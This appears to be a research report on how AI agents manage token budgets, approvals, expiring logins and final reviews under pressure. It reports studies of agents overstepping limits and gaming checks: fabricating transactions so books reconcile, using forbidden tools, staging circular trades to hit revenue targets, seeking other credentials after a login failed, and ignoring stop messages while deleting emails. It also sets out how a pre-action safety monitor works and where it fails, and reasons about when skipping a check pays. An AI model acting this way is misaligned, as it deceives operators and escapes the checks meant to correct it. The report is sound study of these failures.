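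With a window of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarized part of the history and continued. Across all window sizes, Opus 5.5 did this in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. In small windows, it scored worse when it managed its own history than when the software did so automatically, perhaps because it answered too soon.

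GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most from managing its own history. With a window of only 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of questions correctly, compared with 21% with automatic summaries. The window was the same size both times, so the model could have answered many of the questions it missed with automatic summaries by using the same space better.

The same models could also summarize too early. Devoto and colleagues had told them to consider summarizing only when the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, in a 128,000-token window, Opus 5.5 typically began at 16% full and Kimi K3 at 29%. In windows of that size or larger, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about 8 points lower than they did with automatic summaries. That is about seven of 90 questions, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no comparable loss.

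None of the questions required a check, but by analogy, a model that answers when warned seems more likely to skip a final review than one that makes room and continues. Moving the review before the warning might help the first kind of model and make little difference to the second.

Models now wrap up early less often in long sessions, but it still happens. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over to another agent, or trims its work. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Fable 5 worked overnight for eight hours at Cognition and made real progress, while earlier models had stayed on task there for an hour at most. That is one customer's account on the seller's website, and it doesn't show how well the model judged its budget.

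Anthropic says that Fable 5 trims its work mostly when the software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. It advises programmers to hide the count if they can, or else to tell the model that it has plenty of room. Yet the company's task budgets use a countdown to help Claude pace itself. An agent that can't see its budget is less likely to cut a job short, but it also can't tell when to stop working and start the review. Programmers who hide the count would have to build that decision into the software, by reserving tokens for the review or starting it at a fixed point.

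## Approvals, renewed permissions and final checks in agent work

Reserving tokens protects a review that happens once, at a known point. Other oversight obligations come due dozens of times in a run, or whenever a time limit expires, and some need hardly any tokens. The scarce resource may then be a person's attention or a valid login.

| Obligation | What triggers it | What it uses up | Who pays | What happens if it is not met |
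|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an action | An action that could do harm | Tokens for the checker and for another attempt after a block | The user or the company selling the agent | The software blocks the action, and may end the run after many blocks |
| Human approval | A request from the agent | A person's attention and the agent's time | The person who answers | The agent waits, or acts without asking |
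| Renewed permission | The clock | Few tokens, but sometimes a person has to log in | The user | The run fails at once |
| Final review | The end of a task or month | Tokens for the review and repairs, or a reviewer's time | The operator or the reviewer | The work goes out unchecked or with a false record |

### Checks before each action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a Claude Code setting in which a second model judges risky actions before the agent takes them. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. For most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, the second model first gives a one-token answer on whether to block. It reasons about the action at length only if that answer is yes. This second step cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the whole procedure missed 17% of 52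 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead, or ends the run if no user is there. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after an average of $20/0.004 = 5{,}000$ checked actions. A very long unattended run could therefore be stopped with plenty of tokens left.

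Anthropic used to charge users for the checking model's tokens. It stopped doing so on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users on those plans now pay only for the agent's extra attempts after a block.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how checking each action beforehand affects whole tasks in *The Verifier Tax*. Two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They had to confirm a customer's identity, get explicit consent before irreversible changes, and never make up details such as a customer number. In the simplest arrangement, the model acted directly. In another, it planned each step, proposed an action and then checked the proposal against the rules. It had three attempts per turn, after which the software let the last proposal through.

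| Model and setting | Completed without checks (safely) | Completed with checks (safely) | Tokens with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) | 2.0 times as many |

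The checks blocked up to 94% of the proposed actions that broke the rules, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. Safe completion was at least as rare without the checks, so the checks did not cause the low rate.

One reason is that a single violation makes the whole conversation unsafe. If a checker catches 94% of bad proposals and an agent makes ten bad proposals, the chance of catching them all is about 54%. The 94% may also be too high. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where an audit found made-up details in 93.7% of conversations. The paper also bases that model's recovery rate after safety rejections in the shop on just three cases. In one conversation without checks, a customer was reluctant to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the test's database accepted it, and the task counted as a success.

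Allowing more turns made little difference. In a separate set of runs with lower scores overall, Sah and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's limit in the shop from 15 turns to 30, and its success rate rose from 3.2% to 5.2%. Raising the limit further, to as many as 80 turns, brought no more improvement, and safe completion stayed near zero. More attempts after a block would probably not have helped either, because agents that failed three times in a row kept getting the same objection. These agents could not find a permitted alternative. Larger models may do better, and Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way after a block. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that this finding comes from only one study, *The Verifier Tax*, and calls for others to repeat it.

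The additional tokens still matter. Without checks, 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's airline conversations used 53,000 tokens or fewer, but with checks the average was about 90,000. An operator who set a token cap based on the unchecked runs would have set it too low for the average checked conversation. Some of the increase came from planning, which the checked agents also had to do, so the checks alone would have used fewer tokens. The rejected attempts didn't use up turns with the customer, but they lengthened the conversation record, which the agent has to reread at every step.

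### Human approvals

Claude Code's users accept 97% of its requests for permission, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans come up occasionally and determine the rest of the work, while permission requests can arrive hundreds of times a day. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97% acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

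An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, whereas auto mode did equally well throughout.

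A late approval was therefore a worse check than an early one, although reading a command takes no longer at the end of a session. Hospital staff similarly washed their hands less as their shifts went on. The limit is the person's attention, which a bigger token budget can't replace. Testers late in a session had also answered more requests, so either the repetition or the time spent working could be the cause, and asking less often might help more than asking earlier. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing their approvals with its own software.

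Many users waive approvals in advance. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and about half of the active users of its command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without approval.

It is harder to tell how long agents wait for approval. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers, including the researchers, used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, uses a larger collection and reports the wait before each user message. The median was 86 seconds, but one wait in ten lasted more than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours. One user resumed a session after 31 days.

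These figures cover every kind of message, including new tasks. For approvals alone, SyFI TraceLab gives only an upper limit on the wait, which is the time each Codex tool call took beyond the tool's own running time. Half of these gaps were shorter than 0.16 seconds, and 99% were shorter than about 10 seconds. Nobody reads and approves a command in 0.16 seconds, so most calls evidently didn't wait for a person.

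A waiting agent uses no tokens, but the wait can make its next step more expensive. Providers keep a processed copy of the conversation for a while and charge roughly a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, the median step reused about 119,000 tokens, which would cost about as much as 11,900 new ones. If the copy has expired, the provider charges the normal price for all 119,000. According to the project's figures, about one reply in five to Claude and nearly one in three to Codex takes more than five minutes, and the copy may well have expired by then.

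Under a cap on money, a slow answer could therefore make the next step about ten times as expensive and leave too little for a later review. The same delay would use nothing extra under Anthropic's task budget, which counts each piece of material once. A planner also can't reserve a fixed amount for an approval, because the cost depends on when someone responds.

An agent can also lose the instruction to ask for approval. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a computer at home, to a large email inbox. Yue told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software had to summarize the conversation, and the instruction was lost. The agent started deleting emails and kept going despite several messages telling it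 to stop, until Yue ran to the computer. Yue's account appears on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026).

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue, and it may be incomplete. In remarks quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue described deleting all the instructions to "be proactive" that turned up in the agent's files, and perhaps missing one.

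If Yue's explanation is right, the context window filled up, and the summary that made room dropped the instruction to ask for approval. Asking would have needed almost no tokens, so a shortage of them would not have been the problem. A rule that software enforces outside the conversation, like Claude Code's permission requests, would have survived the summary. Zhu and colleagues found that 9.7% of coding sessions went through at least one such summary, and those sessions averaged 3.7 summaries. How often a summary drops an instruction to ask is unknown.

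### Permissions that expire

An agent's permission to work can expire during a long wait for a person. Agents usually reach a model or another service through a login that expires after a fixed time, which can be as short as half an hour. Automatic renewal uses almost no resources, but if it fails, the run ends no matter how many tokens remain.

*All Agents Went Silent Simultaneously* (2026) describes such a failure. One user's Claude Code agents all stopped responding because a single login had expired, and nobody noticed for a long time. Such logins lasted two to four hours, and automatic renewal could fail without any message. There was no warning before the expiry and no way to look up the remaining time, and every task in progress was left unfinished. An agent in this position couldn't have planned around the expiry, however good it was at forecasting.

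The error can also be misleading. In July 2026 a programmer reported 58 failed runs of agents built with software from Cursor, a maker of coding tools. The report, *Cached auth token from exchange_user_api_key (1h TTL) is never refreshed*, describes runs that ended in under three seconds without using any tokens. The program that started them received only a notice that there was an error. A local file held the actual message, which advised logging out and back in.

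The programmer first blamed a login that lasted one hour, but in tests, runs still worked 63 to 90 minutes after login. Another user suspected that several agents were sharing one old login, because restarting the program always helped. A third waited two or three minutes and told the agent to continue, which suggests a temporary usage limit. Cursor later released a fix. An observer who counted these 58 runs as expired permissions might well have been wrong.

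Other users describe failures more closely tied to elapsed time. *Daily morning Authentication error after overnight Cursor session (Windows + Enterprise)* describes an agent that would not work each morning until the user signed in again. *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time* reports the same problem after about a day of using Claude in Apple's programming software. These are all individual complaints, so they show how runs end but not how often they end that way.

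Whether an expired login is a liquidity or a solvency failure depends on whether anyone could have renewed it. Logins to GitHub Copilot, one of the services that OpenClaw can use, expire after about 30 minutes, and OpenClaw originally could not renew them during a run. A helper agent with a two-hour job could not have finished it, whatever order it did the steps in, so the job was insolvent in permissions, even if it had enough tokens. OpenClaw's programmers fixed this in a change called *fix: refresh Copilot token before expiry and retry on auth errors*. The software then renewed the login five minutes before it expired, which made the same job feasible. If somebody could have renewed the login by hand but was asleep when it expired, the failure would have been one of liquidity.

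Login expiry comes closest to a pure effect of timing, since it affects a job that takes 35 minutes but not one that takes 25, even if both use the same number of tokens. But these logins exist mainly to keep strangers out, and renewing one automatically involves no judgment about what the agent is doing. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how agents would treat a renewal that a supervisor had to grant. Anthropic's internal records contain one relevant case, in which an agent whose login failed partway through a task didn't ask for permission but searched the computer's settings for other credentials it could use.

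### Reviews at the end of a task or a month

Finished code often gets no human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that went into established software projects in May and June 2026. GitHub recorded no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. Half of the accepted changes by Codex went in within 11 minutes. Some developers may have read the code before submitting it, which this count would miss. Such a review takes the reviewer's time, and the agent uses tokens only for repairs, so a larger token budget would do little to increase the number of reviews.

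In accounting, agents have to pass a check at the end of every month. AccountingBench, which the AI company Penrose published in 2025, gave models a year of financial records from a real software company and had them close the books each month by recording the transactions and making the balances agree with outside records such as bank statements. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, by the end.

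The models had nevertheless passed the monthly checks. According to passages from Penrose's report quoted in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduced, some had made up transactions or brought in unrelated ones until the totals matched. Penrose had explicitly told them not to. Readers in the discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers do this too and call the result a plug entry.

The decline over the year suggests accumulated error more than a lack of budget. Each month started from the previous month's balances, so an early mistake stayed in the books unless the model found it. A budget too small for a month's work should have caused trouble in the first month as well. It could explain the decline only if later months had more transactions, or if the models drew on one budget for the whole year.

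The two causes can also combine. To reconcile corrupted books honestly, an agent has to trace old mistakes through months of records, which takes more tokens every month. A plug entry takes a few tokens whether the gap is $50 or $50,000. A month's work that would have fitted the token budget with clean books may therefore no longer fit, and the shortcut saves more tokens the longer the errors build up. One could separate the causes by giving a model correct balances at the start of one of the later months, with the same budget. If it then closed the month properly, the inherited errors caused the original failure.

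*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on similar work with different budgets, using 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at the end of a month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, and 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. The researchers chose the tasks because earlier models did badly on them, so ordinary bookkeeping should go better.

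Five of the models also worked with spending caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with $1 and 55.2% with $50. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with $1 and only 4.7 points more with $50. A $1 cap was clearly too small for Fable 5, which is expensive and uses many tokens, but other agents could do much of the same work for that price. Whether a budget is enough for an accounting task therefore depends heavily on the model.

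The $50 budget rarely constrained the models. They used an average of 64.7% of it, and the cap affected at most 16.9% of any model's runs. Three models that Benchek and colleagues ran without a limit did slightly worse than with a cap of 5 million tokens, perhaps because they kept exploring after they had found their best answer.

Within each cap, tasks on which a model spent more tended to have lower scores. Hard tasks use more tokens and also go wrong more often, so someone who looked only at expensive failures could mistake difficulty for a lack of budget. In 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, mistakes in reasoning were the main cause 59% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Fable 5, for instance, had the relevant document and enough budget to read it, but treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 that the company wasn't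 yet free to use.

Each of these tasks started from a fixed set of books, so errors couldn't build up from month to month as they had in AccountingBench. The results show that newer models still make mistakes when they have money left, but not whether those models would use plug entries after six months of their own bookkeeping.

### Missed checks that go unreported

Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes models that correctly identified a discrepancy early on but omitted or contradicted it in the final entry. Someone who read only the final entry would have no reason to look for the discrepancy.

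An omission like this could also hide a missed check. Suppose a coding agent can't run its security review because it has only 3,000 tokens left, or because its login to the scanning service has expired. If it reports this, the operator can pay for more tokens or renew the login, and the review is only delayed. If it hands in the code without comment, the operator doesn't learn that the review never ran.

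Software can record whether a review ran, so nobody has to rely on the agent's summary. This record would expose a review that never started, but it wouldn't have exposed the plug entries in AccountingBench, where the monthly check ran and the books passed.

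## Shortcuts when a task and its rules no longer fit the budget

An agent whose budget can't cover both its work and its checks can stop and report the problem, or it can take a shortcut, as the models in AccountingBench did when they made up transactions to balance the books. One theory predicts riskier behavior near the end of a budget, because an agent with almost nothing left has little to lose. Several experiments have found agents breaking rules under pressure. In many of them, though, the agent could not have reached the goal honestly, so the results bear more on solvency than on due dates.

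### When losses stop at zero

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose rewards add to its budget and whose losses come out of it. The run ends when the budget reaches zero, so a loss bigger than the remaining budget costs the agent only what it has left. If an outcome $Y$ has a full reward of $R(Y)$, an agent with a budget of $b$ effectively receives

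$$\tilde{R}(Y,b) = \max(-b,\ R(Y))$$

With a budget of 10, a loss of 4 counts as 4, but losses of 20 and 100 both count as 10. Limited liability law gives shareholders the same protection, and someone else bears the rest of the loss.

In the paper's example, an AI assistant talks to a user whose patience is the budget. The budget rises by 10 when the user is satisfied and by 1 when they are neutral. It falls by 20 when they are dissatisfied and by 100 when they are very dissatisfied. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can also give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them 10% of the time, or a very detailed answer, which satisfies them 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied 5% of the time.

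| Action | Average reward with full losses | Average reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 |

If the assistant has one turn left, the very detailed answer is now its best choice, although the user could still suffer the full loss of 100. That answer is the best last move at any budget below 50, by the same calculation.

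A harsher penalty wouldn't change this. If the penalty for a very dissatisfied user were 1,000 instead of 100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the operator has to reward a safer alternative instead. In this example, the operator could add more than 8 to the reward for a neutral user, which would make asking for more detail worth more than 9.

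An agent with many turns left has a reason to be careful, because running out of budget would cost it everything it could still earn. The value of having a budget $b$ at turn $t$ is

$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}(Y,b)] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b')\, v_{t+1}(b')$$

The first term is the average reward from the next action, with losses cut off at $b$. The second is the value of the remaining turns, counting only cases where the agent still has some budget $b'$. A risky action can increase the first term while reducing the second. With a low budget, the first term dominates near the end of a run and the second dominates when many turns remain. In the assistant example, the ideal agent stops choosing the risky answer once the conversation length passes a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 turns. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward.

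The same reasoning could apply to skipping a check. Suppose skipping it gains an agent 2 units, but there is a 10% chance that the software detects the skip and ends the run. If the rest of the task is worth 50 units, the expected loss is 5, so the agent should do the check. If the rest is worth only 5, the expected loss is 0.5, so the agent gains more by skipping. A late check would then be more tempting to skip than an early one, even for an agent with enough budget for both. That would be an effect of the due date but not a liquidity failure, since the agent isn't short of anything. This is an inference from the theory, which doesn't include checks.

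The theory fits a trading agent better than a coding agent, because a coding agent's tokens are not its reward and it can't earn more of them by writing good code. The theory also assumes that the agent calculates perfectly.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested a small version on five language models. Each model started with $1 and chose between a coin that always paid $1 and a coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended early if the money ran out. Over three rounds, starting with the risky coin leads to an average final sum of $6.88, versus $6.50 for starting with the safe coin. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose the risky coin when they could reason at length. They chose the safe coin when told to reason briefly, or when the game lasted ten rounds. The other two models, which did not use extended reasoning, always chose the safe coin.

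This fits the theory, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a statistical result. The models' reasoning was also inconsistent. For the last round of the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out that it could lose only what it had, but for the last round of the ten-round game it counted the full $10 loss. It therefore reached the cautious answer partly by overlooking its limited liability.

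### Tasks that the rules made impossible

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested agents under low and high pressure on 1,000 tasks in which the most obvious way to succeed broke a rule. They adapted existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and software tools, and added 50 medical cases.

Jiang and Tang measured rule adherence as the share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied at each step, averaged over the run. If three rules apply throughout a four-step run, an agent that satisfies all three at the first two steps, two at the third and one at the fourth scores 0.75. A score of 0.711 doesn't mean that 71% of runs were free of violations. Goal success is the share of runs in which the agent achieved its goal, whether or not it broke rules.

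| Model | Rule adherence, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 → 0.545 | 0.609 → 0.690 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 → 0.468 | 0.663 → 0.585 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 → 0.397 | 0.481 → 0.500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 → 0.328 | 0.122 → 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 → 0.322 | 0.131 → 0.092 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, and GPT-4o's results fit that description. Llama 3 70B shows a much weaker version of the pattern. The other three models did worse on both measures, so whatever rules they broke didn't make them more successful overall.

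The agents' written reasoning suggests that they broke rules for different reasons. Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o score the reasoning from 0 to 5, where 2 means that the agent forgot or misread a rule and 5 means that it argued that the goal justified breaking one. Qwen3-8B's reasoning averaged 1.6 and GPT-4o's averaged 4.6. Qwen3-8B's failures look more like a lack of ability than deliberate shortcuts, although an average of 1.6 could hide a few deliberate ones.

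Some of the tasks had no solution that obeyed the rules. Failures on these tasks are solvency failures by definition. The right response was to refuse and explain why, which Jiang and Tang counted as a success. The main results combine these tasks with solvable ones, so they can't show how often an agent breaks a rule when it could have finished the task within the rules, as a liquidity failure requires.

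*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when a task stops being feasible. In one simulation, an agent manages investments for 30 periods under a limit on how much it may put into a risky asset. The target return rises every ten periods, except in a control run, where it stays at its initial level.

To see how a target can become impossible, suppose the risky asset returns 15%, everything else returns 5%, and the limit is 20% of the portfolio. The best permitted return is then

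$$0.2 \times 15\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 7\%$$

The agent can reach a target of 6% within the rules, but a target of 8% would require putting 30% into the risky asset.

None of the eight models broke the limit in the first ten periods. Once the target exceeded what a permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%, and it was 84.0% in the last ten periods. In the control runs, the rate stayed at zero. The rate excludes occasions when an agent declined to trade.

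The agents' response also depended on which rule conflicted with their target. In a second simulation, agents set wages, and in the last ten periods the benchmark they had to match was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Yet in the last 20 periods of the first simulation, GPT-5.4 had broken the investment limit every time and GLM-5 nearly every time. In a third simulation, about prices on an online platform, the rising target made no difference for seven of the eight models.

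This is a solvency pattern, because the target and the rule were incompatible however the agents arranged their work. The agents had not run out of money or tokens, so it isn't quite a budget failure. But an agent whose token budget can't cover both a feature and its review faces a similar choice between missing its goal and breaking a rule.

### Urgency without a real shortage

Much of the pressure Jiang and Tang put on agents came from telling them that a task was urgent. In one case, an agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without using a plane, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the user stressed the urgency, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". Without that emphasis, it refused and explained that no permitted route would arrive in time. The task was equally impossible both times, so in this example the urgent language led the agent to take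 the shortcut.

To test this more broadly, Jiang and Tang kept the pressure out of the agent's planning. One model call condensed the user's messages and the tools' error reports into a plain statement of the goal and current situation, and a second call planned from that statement alone. If urgent language had caused the whole fall in rule adherence, this separation should have removed nearly all of it.

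The fall in adherence from low to high pressure shrank from 0.224 to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.166 to 0.146 for GPT-4o. For Qwen3-32B it shrank from 0.130 to 0.047, mostly because the model now followed fewer rules under low pressure. Its adherence under high pressure rose only from 0.328 to 0.354.

Most of GPT-4o's decline therefore remained even when the planner couldn't see the urgent language. The conflict between the goal and the rules may explain the remaining decline. The separation also hid error messages and shortened the text the planner read, so removing urgency may not explain all of the improvement. Other remedies did little. GPT-4o's adherence still fell by 0.172 when its instructions repeated the rules prominently, and by 0.180 when it had to criticize its own plan first.

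*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) also applied pressure through messages, but compared several kinds. It put 12 models through 979 scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that spread copies of themselves. Each scenario gave the agent a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The agent's instructions stated that either would complete the task but that the forbidden one would have serious consequences. The tools were simulated, and the permitted one always returned an error that the agent couldn't fix.

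The agent then received up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, with up to 12 turns to act after each. In the series about time, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. In the series about resources, the agent's processing capacity supposedly fell from nearly full to below 1%, with only one tool call left. The senders also rose in rank, from automated systems to senior executives. These shortages existed only in the messages, so an agent told it had one call left could still make several.

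| Subject of the messages | Runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| Financial losses | 49.0% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% |
| Reduced oversight | 48.2% |
| Deadlines | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent's own future | 45.3% |
| More power for the agent | 42.8% |

Deadlines and shortages did not stand out from other kinds of pressure. Messages suggesting that nobody was watching worked as well as messages about scarce resources, and the strongest kind of pressure differed from the weakest by only about six percentage points. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name had a larger effect, raising its average rate of use from 46.9% to 64.2% even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

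The models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of runs without pressure messages and 46.9% of runs with them. This increase probably overstates the effect of pressure, because agents that received messages also had up to 13 times as many turns and kept running into the same error. A comparison with 12 neutral messages would have shown how much of the increase came from repeated failure.

These results also cover an earlier generation of models, whose violation rates varied widely. Under pressure, o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. The models almost always said no when Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they were allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the violations.

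Since agents responded to shortages that weren't real, an agent that misjudges its remaining budget might take a shortcut it didn't need.

### Shortcuts that nobody asked for

In the Tokyo case and in *PropensityBench*, someone pressured the agent. Ling and colleagues tested whether agents also break rules when nobody does. They wrote 828 separate decision scenarios about investments, market trading, financial advice, wages and online prices. In some, the user asked the agent to break a rule. In others, someone else did, such as a manager or a client. In the rest, nobody asked, and the agent only had a performance goal.

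When nobody asked them to, the models broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions. GPT-5.4 broke rules about equally often with no request (11.4%), when the user asked (11.3%) and when someone else asked (9.4%).

The investment limit produced the sharpest contrast. All eight models refused every time a user asked them to exceed it, but two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when given only a return target. Models may pay attention to a rule when asked to break it, but only to the result when given a target. Testing agents by asking them to skip their security reviews could therefore miss agents that skip them unprompted.

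Many of these decisions involved privacy, discrimination or misleading customers and had little to do with scarcity. They show that a goal alone can produce a violation, but not that a shortage makes one more likely.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tested newer models in a simulated coffee market where six AI agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The study gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. An agent that missed it would lose its role. The instructions added that only revenue counted and that the agent could decide how to achieve it.

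OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and proposed a circular trade to its rival. Each would sell the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price, with payment due after 90 days. Both could record $30,000 in revenue within the 30-day run without gaining anything.

Sugiura and colleagues also tried a target of $8,000 in net income. Under the simulation's simpler accounting rules, a sale counted as profit at once, while purchased goods stayed on the books at the price paid. Two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other 1 kg of unroasted coffee for $12,000. The coffee had cost about $7, so each recorded a profit of nearly $12,000. Under stricter rules, the simulation ended by reducing the value of leftover stock to recent market prices, which made such trades unprofitable.

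| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, simpler rules | Income target, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table counts runs with a circular trade at an inflated price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target as GPT-6 Astra but refused every time, explaining that the trade had no economic substance. So only some newer models still take shortcuts. The stricter rules didn't make the two GPT-6 Astra agents honest. They stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the new valuation allowed.

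With only three runs per pair, the exact counts mean little. The instructions also nearly invited the trades, since they told the agents to ignore everything except the target and didn't mention fraud. In longer runs without a target, Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct, and no model they evaluated even messaged the rival roaster.

### When in a run the shortcuts came

If running short at a due date causes shortcuts, they should become more common as the date approaches. In *CoffeeBench*, they came early. On the first day, before it could have run short of anything, GPT-6 Astra proposed inflating revenue. In one run with the income target, it proposed on day 4 a trade for around day 26, and the two agents then moved it up to day 7. A week later, the rival turned down both retailers' orders, because roasting would have used up the overpriced kilogram and turned its recorded value into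 a cost. The agents seem to have planned around the target from the start.

The violations in *PropensityBench* also came early. On average, 58% of each model's violations happened before the second of the 12 messages, and less than 4% happened after the last two. Part of this decline is automatic, because a run ended as soon as the agent used the forbidden tool. But GPT-4o, which held out longest on average, used the tool in about 11% of its remaining runs after the first message and only about 4% after the last. These figures combine all six kinds of pressure, so they could hide a late rise in the runs about deadlines.

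The passage of time alone didn't cause violations in the investment simulation. In the control runs, where the target stayed the same, the agents obeyed the limit for all 30 periods. Agents broke it only after the target became impossible, and they might well have broken it sooner if the target had become impossible in period 5.

When Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning tasks to more than 50 steps without feedback, agents satisfied fewer of the traveler's requirements. This is consistent with models becoming less accurate as their context grows, which can happen without a shortage of tokens.

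None of these experiments changed when a check was due while keeping the resources it required fixed, and none made an agent draw on a shrinking budget for a check. They support the view that agents break rules when they can't otherwise reach a goal, but they don't show whether an agent with a feasible task would skip a check because it falls due late.

In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura and colleagues tested the threat of an audit by adding one sentence to the instructions for two GPT-6 Astra roasters. It warned that an outside auditor would review every transaction after the 30 days and report any trade not made at a market price. The inflated trades disappeared from all three runs. The agents sold real coffee below cost instead, and the first roaster's average revenue fell from $34,514 to $17,252, below the $20,000 target. A sentence that prohibited the inflated trades as fraud worked equally well.

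A purely self-interested agent of the kind Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe should have ignored the audit, which could not penalize it until the run was over. The warning may have worked just because, like the prohibition, it made clear that the trades were unacceptable. The audit also used none of the agents' money or time. A coding agent that has to spend its last 3,000 tokens on its own review could fail to complete the review even if it would never fake one.

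## Agents that run simulated businesses

When an agent runs a simulated business, its budget is the firm's cash, and liquidity and solvency have their ordinary financial meanings. These simulations usually end when the cash runs out, so they record each failure as a shortage of cash. Whether the firm was also insolvent depends on its other assets and its debts that day, which most published results don't include.

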